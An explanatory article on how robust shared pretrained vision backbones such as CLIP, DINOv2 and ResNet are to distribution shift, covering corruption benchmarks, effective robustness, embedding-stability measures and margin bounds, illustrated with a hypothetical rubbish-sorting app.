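# Why the robustness of shared backbone networks to distribution shift matters for the applications built on them

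## What is a backbone network, and who depends on one?

A backbone is a pretrained neural network that turns an input, most often an image, into a set of numbers that other models use. Most developers of computer vision systems now start with a backbone that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. They attach a small model of their own and train it for a specific task, such as sorting waste or reading chest X-rays. Many applications can use the same backbone, so its robustness, meaning how reliable its outputs remain when new images differ from its training images, matters to people who had no part in training it and often cannot inspect its training data.

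*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri et al., 2023), which compared publicly available backbones across more than 1,500 training runs, lists the advantages that make shared backbones popular: an application needs less data of its own, training takes less time and computing, and a backbone trained on images from many domains can pass some robustness on to the tasks that use it. How much robustness carries over is an open question.

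### From photograph to prediction

Write f for the backbone and g for the head, the smaller model that turns the backbone's output into an answer for one task. The application's prediction for an input x is then

g(f(x)).

Suppose a town offers a phone app that tells residents which of four bins a piece of rubbish belongs in, and its developers chose the base version of DINOv2, a backbone from Meta. A resident photographs a milk carton. The app scales and crops the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 150,528 numbers. *Vision Transformer (base-sized model) trained using DINOv2*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes how the network processes the image. The network cuts it into fixed-size patches (here 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels), converts each patch into a vector, adds one more vector to represent the whole image, and gives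 the vectors information about position. Its layers then mix information between the vectors. At the end, the extra vector is a list of 768 numbers called the embedding, z = f(x).

The app's head is a single linear layer. For each bin k it has 768 weights w_k and one constant b_k, from which it computes a score

s_k = w_k · z + b_k,

and the app names the bin with the highest score. Four bins require 3,076 weights and constants. The backbone has about 86 million, so the developers trained roughly one parameter in 28,000 of their own system.

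The head g receives only the embedding that the backbone f produces, not the pixels. If f maps images of a milk carton and a cardboard box to the same embedding, g must give both the same answer, however carefully its developers trained it.

Heads can be more complex than this. An object detector has to draw boxes around objects, so it needs features for each part of the image. The backbone gives it a dense array of features instead of the single vector a classifier would use.

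### Linear probing and fine-tuning

The developers in this example used linear probing, which means they left the backbone frozen and trained only a linear head. They could also have fine-tuned the backbone by continuing to train its weights on photographs of rubbish. Fine-tuning replaces f with a modified network f′, and the prediction becomes g(f′(x)).

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) ranked several methods by how much of the original network they leave unchanged, from probing, which changes none of the backbone's weights, to fine-tuning, which changes all of them. BitFit, which falls between the two, updates only the network's additive constants and leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged.

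With a frozen backbone, a company can compute an embedding once and feed it to twenty heads, but with fine-tuning it has to store and run a separate network for each task. Fine-tuning often gives better accuracy on the task, and Goldblum and colleagues describe frozen backbones as atypical in object detection. But in a model card on Hugging Face, DINOv3's developers say they expect fine-tuning to increase the biases in the features, because it tunes them to the labels of the new task.

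Whether applications freeze or fine-tune a backbone also affects what they share. Two applications that probe the same frozen network receive identical embeddings for the same photograph, but if they fine-tune the network, they share only the starting weights, and their models then diverge by an amount that depends on their data and training.

### The backbones that recur in the research

The best-known versions of the ResNet and Swin architectures were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people labeled by category. ResNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes a version with 25.6 million parameters and lists it as both an image classifier and a feature backbone. A developer can remove the final classifying layer and use the rest as f. Swin is a transformer that compares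 patches within small windows and shifts those windows from layer to layer.

OpenAI developed CLIP in January 2021 and trained it on images paired with text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and according to OpenAI's *Model Card*, training maximises the similarity between their outputs for matching pairs. CLIP can therefore classify images without a trained head. A developer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", computes the phrases' embeddings, and picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The phr、ases' embeddings take the place of the weights w_k.

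DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned from images alone, without labels or captions. Roughly, their training rewards a network for giving matching outputs to different crops of the same image. This is called self-supervised training because the targets come from the images themselves.

The best of these depends on the task and changes as new models are released. Goldblum and colleagues ranked two ImageNet-trained networks (one a Swin) and a CLIP model highest overall. Their comparison included the original DINO but neither of its successors.

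### When new data differ from old

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different joint distribution P(x, y) from its training data, where x is the image and y is the correct label. This distribution can change in several ways, all of which could affect the town's app.

In winter, residents photograph their rubbish in the dark. This changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), but not the relation between image and label, P(y | x), because a dimly lit carton still belongs in the same bin. Such a change is usually called covariate shift.

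After New Year, glass bottles go from 10% of the rubbish to 30%. The bottles look the same as before, so P(x | y) is unchanged, but the class frequencies P(y) have changed. This is called label shift, and it can change the correct answer for ambiguous images. For example, a blurred photograph might have features that are four times as likely to appear in a photograph of glass as in one of other rubbish. When glass makes up 10% of the rubbish, the odds of glass are 4 × 10/90, a probability of 31%, so the app should answer "not glass". At 30%, the odds are 4 × 30/70, a probability of 63%, so the app should answer "glass" for the same photograph.

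Then the council decides that drink cartons go in the plastics bin instead of the paper bin. A carton looks the same and has the same embedding as before, but its correct label has changed from paper to plastics. Researchers call this change in P(y | x) concept shift.

A better backbone would help with the dark photographs. It would do nothing about the council's decision, which requires a new head, and little about the extra bottles, which require adjusting the head's scores to the new frequencies. Backbone robustness therefore mainly concerns changes in the inputs, and the standard tests reflect this. For instance, Goldblum and colleagues took networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. They also trained car detectors on about 10,000 street scenes from a video game and tested them on photographs of real streets.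 In practice, the different kinds of shift tend to occur together, as when midwinter brings both darker photographs and more bottles.

A system built on a backbone has two sets of training data, and a photograph can be typical of one set but unusual for the other. The town's developers know which photographs they used to train g, but they may know very little about those used to train f. OpenAI, for example, says that CLIP's data came largely from a crawl of the internet and is skewed towards developed nations and towards younger, male users, and that it will not release the dataset.

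### Accuracy is not stability

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Prediction stability is the degree to which a prediction stays the same when something changes that should not matter, such as a slight camera movement, the make of the scanner or the model version. A system can have high accuracy and low stability, or the reverse.

In a hypothetical test, testers photograph 100 pieces of rubbish twice each, one second apart, and run two models on the 200 photographs. When Model A gets a piece wrong, it gives the same wrong answer for both photographs.

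| | Right on both photographs | Right on only one | Wrong on both | Accuracy | Objects whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 0 of 100 |
| Model B | 80 | 20 | 0 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 20 of 100 |

To distinguish these models, testers have to compare predictions on pairs of near-identical inputs, x and x′, and count how often g(f(x)) differs from g(f(x′)). Scoring photographs one at a time does not reveal the difference. Model B is as unstable in this test as its accuracy allows, because it has 20 wrong answers and each can make at most one pair disagree.

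Stability alone doesn't make Model A better, since an app that answered "paper" to everything would be perfectly stable. A resident who takes a second photograph will catch every one of Model B's mistakes because the two answers will disagree, whereas Model A will repeat its ten errors however many photographs the resident takes. Instability does the most damage when nobody takes a second picture, because the answer then depends on how someone happened to take the first. Laboratories that examine tissue have this problem. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, note that a backbone can map two images of the same tissue from different scanners to markedly different points in its feature space.

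### How widely developers share backbones

Worry about shared networks began with language models. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) pointed out that Google Search used BERT, a language backbone from Google, as one of its signals. Bommasani and colleagues counted 24 million downloads of BERT in a single month of 2022. The 2021 paper warned that relying on a few such models "creates single points of failure", because every adapted model inherits the defects of the original. Improvements spread the same way. Whether applications that share a backbone fail on the same cases is a separate empirical question.

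Most of the public evidence on sharing comes from Hugging Face's model hub. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. A later summary, The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), adds that no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August, which suggests that developers keep using old networks for a long time.

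Some evidence points the other way. Hugging Face, drawing on *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), reports that industry's share fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, with independent developers taking up much of the difference. But many of those independents compress, adapt and redistribute models that larger organisations trained, so more uploaders may not mean more backbones.

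These figures cover all kinds of models. For vision backbones, the hub's pages list a count for the preceding month. The count for the plain DINOv2 model, from Hugging Face's *Dinov2*, is old. The more recent count, from Hugging Face's *dinov2 with registers base*, is for a variant with a few extra internal vectors.

| Backbone | Downloads in a month | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.8 million | Hugging Face, April 2026 |
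| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33 million | Hugging Face, May 2026 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 6.4 million | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Google ViT-B/16 (ImageNet-21k) | 2.17 million | Hugging Face, May 2026 |
| Microsoft ResNet-18 | 368,000 | Hugging Face, May 2026 |
| Microsoft ResNet-50 | 306,000 | Hugging Face, May 2026 |
| DINOv2 base | 9.19 million | Hugging Face, January 2025 |
| DINOv2 base with registers | 142,000 | Hugging Face, August 2026 |
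| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 502,000 | Hugging Face, September 2025 |

The three CLIP rows are a reason to read the other counts with caution. It would be surprising if four-fifths of CLIP's users had left within three months, and a change in a few automated systems that fetch the files repeatedly seems a likelier explanation. Hugging Face says that such systems inflate the counts of small models. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that a download is the retrieval of a file. One retrieval may end in an abandoned experiment, or in a product with a million users. Some programs may also use only the text encoder in CLIP's files, and developers can get ResNet from many other places. The counts show that a handful of networks are very widely circulated, but not how many applications depend on each.

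The hub has some examples of these applications. FashionCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned for clothing and other fashion products, had 2.44 million downloads in the April list, and Microsoft's BiomedCLIP, for medical and biological images, had 831,000. Analytics Vidhya's *Top 10 Downloaded Open-Source Models on HuggingFace* mentions a detector of sexual images and models that classify faces. In pathology, Filiot and colleagues write that most recent backbones use the DINOv2 or DINOv3 training methods, and that pipelines for predicting biomarkers and patient survival are built on these backbones. The pathology models share a training method more than a set of weights, since their developers train them on tissue images. A flaw in the DINOv2 method could therefore affect them all, but a quirk in the network that Meta released would not necessarily do so.

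OpenAI's model card for CLIP describes the network as a research output. It places "any deployed use case", commercial or not, out of scope, on the grounds that performance varies a great deal with the choice of categories and that each task needs its own testing. That leaves the testing to whoever builds the application.

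## How much do a backbone's outputs change when the images change?

The developers of the town's rubbish app could test their backbone in two ways. They could run the whole app on dark or blurred photographs whose correct answers they know, and count the mistakes. Or they could pass a photograph and several altered copies of it through the backbone alone, and measure how far apart the embeddings are. Counting mistakes measures what residents care about, but it requires labels, and the result depends on the head as well as the backbone. The second test requires neither labels nor a head, but the developers can't work out from the distances alone how many answers will change.

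### Accuracy on corrupted images

The best-known accuracy test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) presented in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity, making 75 damaged versions of the test set. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network handles kinds of damage that are new to it.

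Some corruptions are harder than others: fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compared each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E_s,c is a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and A_s,c is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c),

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually multiplied by 100. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7, so it made roughly 77% as many mistakes as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or 55% as many mistakes. Much of its advantage disappeared when the images got worse. To isolate this effect, the relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error rate from every term before dividing. By that measure ResNets held up no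 better than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly worse.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the test to detectors and dropped the comparison with AlexNet. Their mean performance under corruption is a plain average over the 15 corruptions and five severities,

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P_c,s,

where P is average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects and placing boxes around them. Relative performance under corruption is the share of the clean score that survives:

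rPC = mPC / P_clean.

On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a standard detector with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept 50% of its clean score (its rPC). On street scenes with many small objects, the same type of detector kept only 33%.

Michaelis and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the detector. A larger backbone raised the score by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. A more elaborate head on the original backbone raised it by 4.9 points on clean images but only 2.5 on corrupted ones. They attribute the difference to the head's inability to recover information that the backbone failed to encode.

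*Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, 2023) found a similar dependence in models that outline objects pixel by pixel. On COCO images with 17 kinds of corruption, one such model kept 68% of its score with a ResNet-50 backbone and 81% with a large Swin. Blur and compression lowered scores the most. The share of its score that a model keeps is not enough to judge it by, since Painter kept the largest share on COCO but had the lowest score on uncorrupted images.

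To measure prediction stability directly, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways a pixel at a time. Their flip probability is the fraction of neighbouring frames that receive different predictions:

FP = P(prediction for frame j ≠ prediction for frame j − 1).

For random noise, they compare each noisy frame with the clean original instead. The measure needs no labels, and they found that it does not always track corruption robustness.

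### Effective robustness

Models are also hard to compare under natural distribution shifts, in which nobody has edited the images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still one point more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points, compared with five for the first.

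Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For 78 standard models, trained without any special attempt at robustness, accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on shifted images very well. On ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers collected by imitating the original procedure, the models fell almost exactly on one line. Effective robustness is a model's height above that line:

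ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted set, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the calculation. The analyst converts each accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p) − ln(1 − p), fits a straight line to the standard models, uses it to predict the new model's accuracy on the shifted set, and converts the prediction back to a percentage. Suppose the line predicts that a shift lowers the log-odds by 0.6. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy should then get 68.7% on the shifted set, so the model that got 75% has an effective robustness of 6.3 points. The model with 90% ordinary accuracy should get 83.2%, but it got 76%, which is 7.2 points below the line.

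A model can be above the line and still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. On one set of video clips, scored by the worst frame in each neighbourhood, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 models among them were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network without this training. Their accuracy on ordinary frames had fallen even further, which put them above the line.

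Most robustness techniques available in 2020 gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. Training on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped a little, at best narrowing the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. CLIP models did better. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) placed two of them above the line on all seven natural shifts it examined, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models lose only about 6 points on ImageNetV2. The 2022 paper also reports that randomly discarding training images lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its effective robustness, so the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the number of images.

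### How far the embedding moves

A change in the embedding affects accuracy only when it alters an answer. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the change in embeddings directly. They start with an image x, an editing operation P such as JPEG compression, and a range K of settings for that operation, one of which leaves the image unchanged. The backbone f produces an embedding for each version of the image, scaled to length 1, so all the embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1.

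Their cosine measure uses the two embeddings that point in the most different directions:

R_cs = (1 − smallest cosine between any two embeddings) / 2.

R_cs is 0 if every version has the same embedding and 1 if two versions point in opposite directions. They also considered half the largest straight-line distance between embeddings, but this is the square root of R_cs and contains the same information.

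DivergenceRadius takes all the versions into account. It is the radius of the smallest ball that holds every embedding, or formally the smallest r for which some centre c satisfies

‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖ ≤ r for every setting k in K.

Liu and colleagues wanted a measure with five properties:

- It stays between 0 and 1.
- It never falls when the range of settings widens.
- It is 0 when all versions have the same embedding.
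- It is 1 when embeddings spread out so evenly that they sum to zero.
- It does not change when someone rotates the whole embedding space.

DivergenceRadius has all five properties. The cosine and distance measures lack only the one about evenly spread embeddings. For example, three embeddings spaced 120 degrees apart on a unit circle could hardly be more scattered, but the cosine between any two is −0.5, so R_cs is only 0.75. The smallest ball around them has a radius of 1.

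This difference is mostly theoretical, because the embeddings of slightly altered photographs never spread that widely. The measures are also close for geometric reasons, since the radius of the smallest ball containing the points is always between half and about 71% of the largest distance between them.

A more serious limitation is that none of these measures accounts for how far apart the embeddings of different photographs are. A backbone that gave every image the same embedding would get a perfect score. Liu and colleagues came close to building such a backbone when they fine-tuned CLIP for stability alone. Its average DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01 and its accuracy to 0.16%. The limitation also affects comparisons between models, because a small movement in a backbone that packs its embeddings into a narrow region may matter as much as a large movement in one that spreads them out.

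### Six backbones and nine corruptions

Liu and colleagues tested four CLIP models (two vision transformers and two ResNets) and two DINOv2 models. They used photographs from ImageNet, dishes from Food101, and indoor scenes from NYU-Depth V2, a dataset for estimating how far each pixel is from the camera. For each of nine corruptions, they sampled five evenly spaced settings across a range they considered realistic, such as JPEG quality from 30 to 70.

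They also measured the effect on applications. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified images by comparing them with phrases, without a trained head. DINOv2 ViT-g/14 had a linear classifier for ImageNet and Food101 and a small head for depth. The table gives average accuracy in percent, except in the last column, which gives the root mean squared error of the depth estimates (lower is better).

| Corruption | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 | DINOv2, depth error |
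|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 65.1 | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.2 | 0.37 |
| Brightness | 66.3 | 85.7 | 88.4 | 90.8 | 0.36 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 | 90.9 | 91.8 | 0.35 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 87.0 | 0.39 |
| Elastic distortion | 63.5 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 0.38 |
| Fog | 66.0 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 0.38 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 0.47 |
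| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 | 86.6 | 89.7 | 0.37 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 0.38 |

On ImageNet, CLIP lost 9.4 points under glass blur, and DINOv2's largest loss was 4.4 points, under defocus blur. Changing the contrast hardly mattered on ImageNet. Frost was the worst corruption for both on Food101, where CLIP lost 12.7 points and DINOv2 lost 9.1. Frost also raised the depth error by about a third, while no other corruption raised it by more than 0.04.

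DINOv2 usually lost less than CLIP in these tests, but that does not show that its training method is better. The DINOv2 model had nearly four times as many parameters, and its classifiers had learned from labelled examples of each task.

The embedding measurements allow fairer comparisons. CLIP's vision transformers had a smaller DivergenceRadius than its ResNets of roughly similar size under every corruption and on every dataset. The CLIP and DINOv2 versions of ViT-L/14 have the same architecture and size. DINOv2's embeddings moved less than CLIP's under six corruptions but more under defocus blur, elastic distortion and frost. On ImageNet, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, and under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. If a photograph has a radius of 0.146, the embeddings of any two of its versions are at most about 17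 degrees apart.

Size had opposite effects in the CLIP and DINOv2 families. The larger CLIP transformer's outputs changed more than the smaller one's under every corruption and on every dataset, and the same was true of the larger CLIP ResNet, with a few exceptions on Food101. The larger DINOv2 model's outputs always changed less. Liu and colleagues suggest that models trained on image-text pairs respond differently to scale than models trained on images alone. That may be right, but the DINOv2 result rests on a single pair of models, and the CLIP transformers differ in patch size as well as parameter count. A developer should not assume that a larger version of a backbone is more stable.

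Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as DivergenceRadius rose, which is the most useful finding for the town's developers. Across the nine corruptions, the correlation between average radius and average loss of accuracy was between 0.89 and 0.94, depending on the dataset and classifier. The cosine measure did almost exactly as well. Liu and colleagues also fitted a line to half of the test images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half, with small errors. A developer who had fitted such a line on labelled photographs could then estimate the loss of accuracy from a new kind of blur without labelling more photographs.

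The relation holds for averages, but only loosely. CLIP's ImageNet embeddings moved furthest under defocus blur, but glass blur reduced its accuracy more. In the depth experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted the images by radius and averaged within four equal groups before plotting, which hides most of the variation between individual images.

### Newer backbones and natural shifts

In *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's researchers compared their new backbone with its rivals. They froze each network, trained a linear classifier on ImageNet, and tested it on several shifted sets. Two of the rivals, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, learned from images paired with text, as CLIP did. ImageNet-R contains renditions, including cartoons, graffiti, embroidery and origami, according to Goldblum and colleagues. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet contain photographs that researchers chose or staged to be difficult. Lower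 scores are better in the ImageNet-C column, and higher scores are better in the others.

| Backbone | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (7B) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |

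DINOv3 scored 10 points higher than DINOv2 on renditions and nearly 13 points higher on ObjectNet, but only about one point higher on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Two backbones can therefore score almost the same on a standard test and very differently on shifted data. All four backbones still lost 7 or 8 points on ImageNetV2, even though its photographs are meant to resemble the originals.

Object detection gave a similar result. A detector on a frozen DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO, barely ahead of a fully fine-tuned rival at 65.3. On COCO-O, which shows the same object classes under six kinds of shift, it scored 66.4 against 64.0, and its effective robustness was 36.8 points against 34.7. These figures come from DINOv3's developers and are for a model with 7 billion parameters, far larger than the ViT-L/16 version that many people download. They may therefore overstate the performance of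 the network an application would use.

Published studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether DINOv2's embeddings are robust. Liu and colleagues described their six models, including two DINOv2 models, as generally non-robust. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's patch embeddings for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after the images were blurred or reduced in resolution, and concluded that the embeddings remained well aligned even when the images had visibly deteriorated. Both can be right, because an embedding may stay close enough to its original for reconstructing a picture, which is the purpose of *Align & Invert*, and still move far enough to lower a classifier's accuracy by several points.

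Accuracy also depends on where in the backbone a head takes its input. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tested a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. Probing activations inside the last layer instead of its output raised accuracy from 45.1% to 48.4% on sketches, but only from 74.5% to 74.8% on images with speckle noise. The same change added more than 7 percentage points on ordinary photographs of food, so it seems to make the features more useful in general rather than specifically more robust.

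### What synthetic corruptions cannot show

In the DINOv3 comparison, SigLIP 2 beat DINOv2 by 11 points on renditions and 12 on ObjectNet, but did clearly worse on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Anyone who chose between them by corruption score would have picked the model that did worse on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had found the same weak connection in older networks. Among nonstandard models, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. A few individual corruptions, such as Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but none did so consistently.

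Michaelis and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that detectors that did better on synthetic corruptions also did better in rain, snow and fog. Their fog was computer-generated, but they also used real footage of driving in bad weather and at night. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Artificial snow resembles real snow, so results on one should help predict results on the other, but it doesn't resemble a cartoon of a dog or a chair photographed from an odd angle. For the town's app, a corruption test would be a reasonable guide to performance on dark or shaky photographs but a poor guide to performance on a new style of packaging.

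Averages over severity can also hide a sudden failure. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them at ten increasing noise levels. Among ResNet-50 models given ordinary training, those that did best at level 4 classified 97.4% of digits correctly at that level, 84.0% at level 5 and 54.8% at level 6. Testing only up to level 4 would have shown almost no problem. Classifying digits is much simpler than classifying photographs, so a large backbone's accuracy may collapse at a different point, but a single average could not show where.

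These tests have two other gaps. First, ImageNet-C and the experiments of Liu and colleagues apply one main corruption at a time, but a resident's photograph of a bottle on a winter night may be dark, noisy, blurred and compressed all at once. Second, Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for models trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Some backbones are now trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet, which probably include plenty of blur and JPEG compression, so a good score may partly reflect that training.

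The embedding measure DivergenceRadius requires several versions of the same picture. These are easy to make with artificial blur but usually impossible to get for natural shifts, because a sketch of a dog is not an altered copy of any particular photograph. Pathology is a partial exception, because a laboratory can scan one piece of tissue on two machines. Without such pairs, pathology researchers can use a robustness index, which measures whether an embedding's nearest neighbours share its biological class or only its medical centre.

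## How does an error in the backbone reach an application?

Most changes in an embedding do no harm, but an embedding can cause the head to name the wrong bin in the town's app in three ways. Damage to a photograph can move its embedding across the boundary between two bins. The backbone can give nearly the same embedding to two things that look different, which leaves the head little to distinguish them by. Or the embedding can reflect where and how someone took the photograph more strongly than what is in it, and the head can learn to rely on those circumstances.

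### Crossing the decision boundary

A head that answers one yes-or-no question, such as "Is this glass?", computes a single score, s = w · z + b, and answers yes if the score is positive. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no answers, so we can assume w has length 1. The size of the score, |s|, is then the distance from the embedding to the boundary, which is called the photograph's decision margin.

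Suppose the photograph has a DivergenceRadius of r, meaning that a ball of radius r holds the embeddings of all its altered versions. Let z be the original's embedding, z′ the embedding of an altered version and c the centre of the ball. Both embeddings are within r of the centre, so

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ‖z′ − c‖ + ‖c − z‖ ≤ 2r.

The constant b cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

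|s′ − s| = |w · (z′ − z)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ 2r.

If the margin is larger than 2r, none of the alterations can change the answer.

Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14. With those values, compression can change a score by at most 0.076 for DINOv2 and 0.168 for CLIP. A photograph with a margin of 0.10 would therefore keep its answer with DINOv2, but might not with CLIP, because CLIP's limit exceeds the margin. Under defocus blur, CLIP has the lower limit, 0.216 compared with 0.292 for DINOv2, so a photograph with a margin of 0.25 would be guaranteed to keep its answer only with CLIP.

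These averages are only an illustration, because a guarantee for one photograph requires that photograph's own radius, which may be well above the average. The measured radius may also be slightly too small, because Liu and colleagues sampled five settings from each range, and one in between could move the embedding further. The shortfall is probably minor, since in their trial with JPEG compression the average radius had almost stopped growing once they sampled five evenly spaced settings. Margins also depend on the backbone, which matters more. If heads trained on DINOv2 tend to have smaller margins than heads trained on CLIP, DINOv2's smaller radius may not protect more photographs.

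The bound is also pessimistic. A score changes by the full 2r only if the two embeddings are at opposite ends of a diameter parallel to w. In 768 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any particular w, so a movement of 0.168 would change the score by about 0.006. But JPEG compression lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.3 points, so part of the movement it causes must be in directions that affect the classifier's output.

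Because the town's app chooses among four bins, the margin depends on differences between scores. Suppose a milk carton scores 0.42 for paper and 0.30 for plastics, and the two weight vectors are 1.2 apart. The distance to the boundary between paper and plastics is (0.42 − 0.30) / 1.2 = 0.10. The developers would repeat the calculation for the other two bins and take the smallest of the three results as the margin.

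### A published bound for linear probes

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a condition of this kind for adversarial attacks. Instead of a list of corruptions, they considered every change δ to the pixels that is smaller than some limit ε. If a linear head gives image x the label y, no such change can alter the label as long as

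‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

for every δ within the limit. The right-hand side is the margin from the milk carton example.

Their other theorem concerns the average loss, the quantity that training minimises, instead of individual images. It uses an adversarial sensitivity score S, which is the largest distance an attack can move an image's embedding, averaged over n images. Computing S requires neither labels nor a head. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

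L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · M(W) · S + C₂ √(ln(2/ρ) / 2n),

where L is the expected loss on ordinary images and L_adv is the expected loss under the worst attack on each image. C₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, C₂ is the largest possible loss, and M(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, C₁ is 2 and M(W) is the length of the longest weight vector. The last term allows for luck in the choice of images and shrinks as n grows.

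The theorem requires a linear head, a bounded loss that does not change abruptly, and images drawn independently from the data the application will receive. S must also be measured on the backbone that the application uses, because Nern and colleagues found that the score before fine-tuning did not predict robustness afterwards.

They tested both results on two backbones that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, one on CIFAR-100, a set of very small photographs, and the other on ImageNet. They froze each backbone and trained linear heads for three tasks: CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (landscapes and buildings).

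| Backbone trained on | Task | Sensitivity score S | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Images that meet the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
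| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

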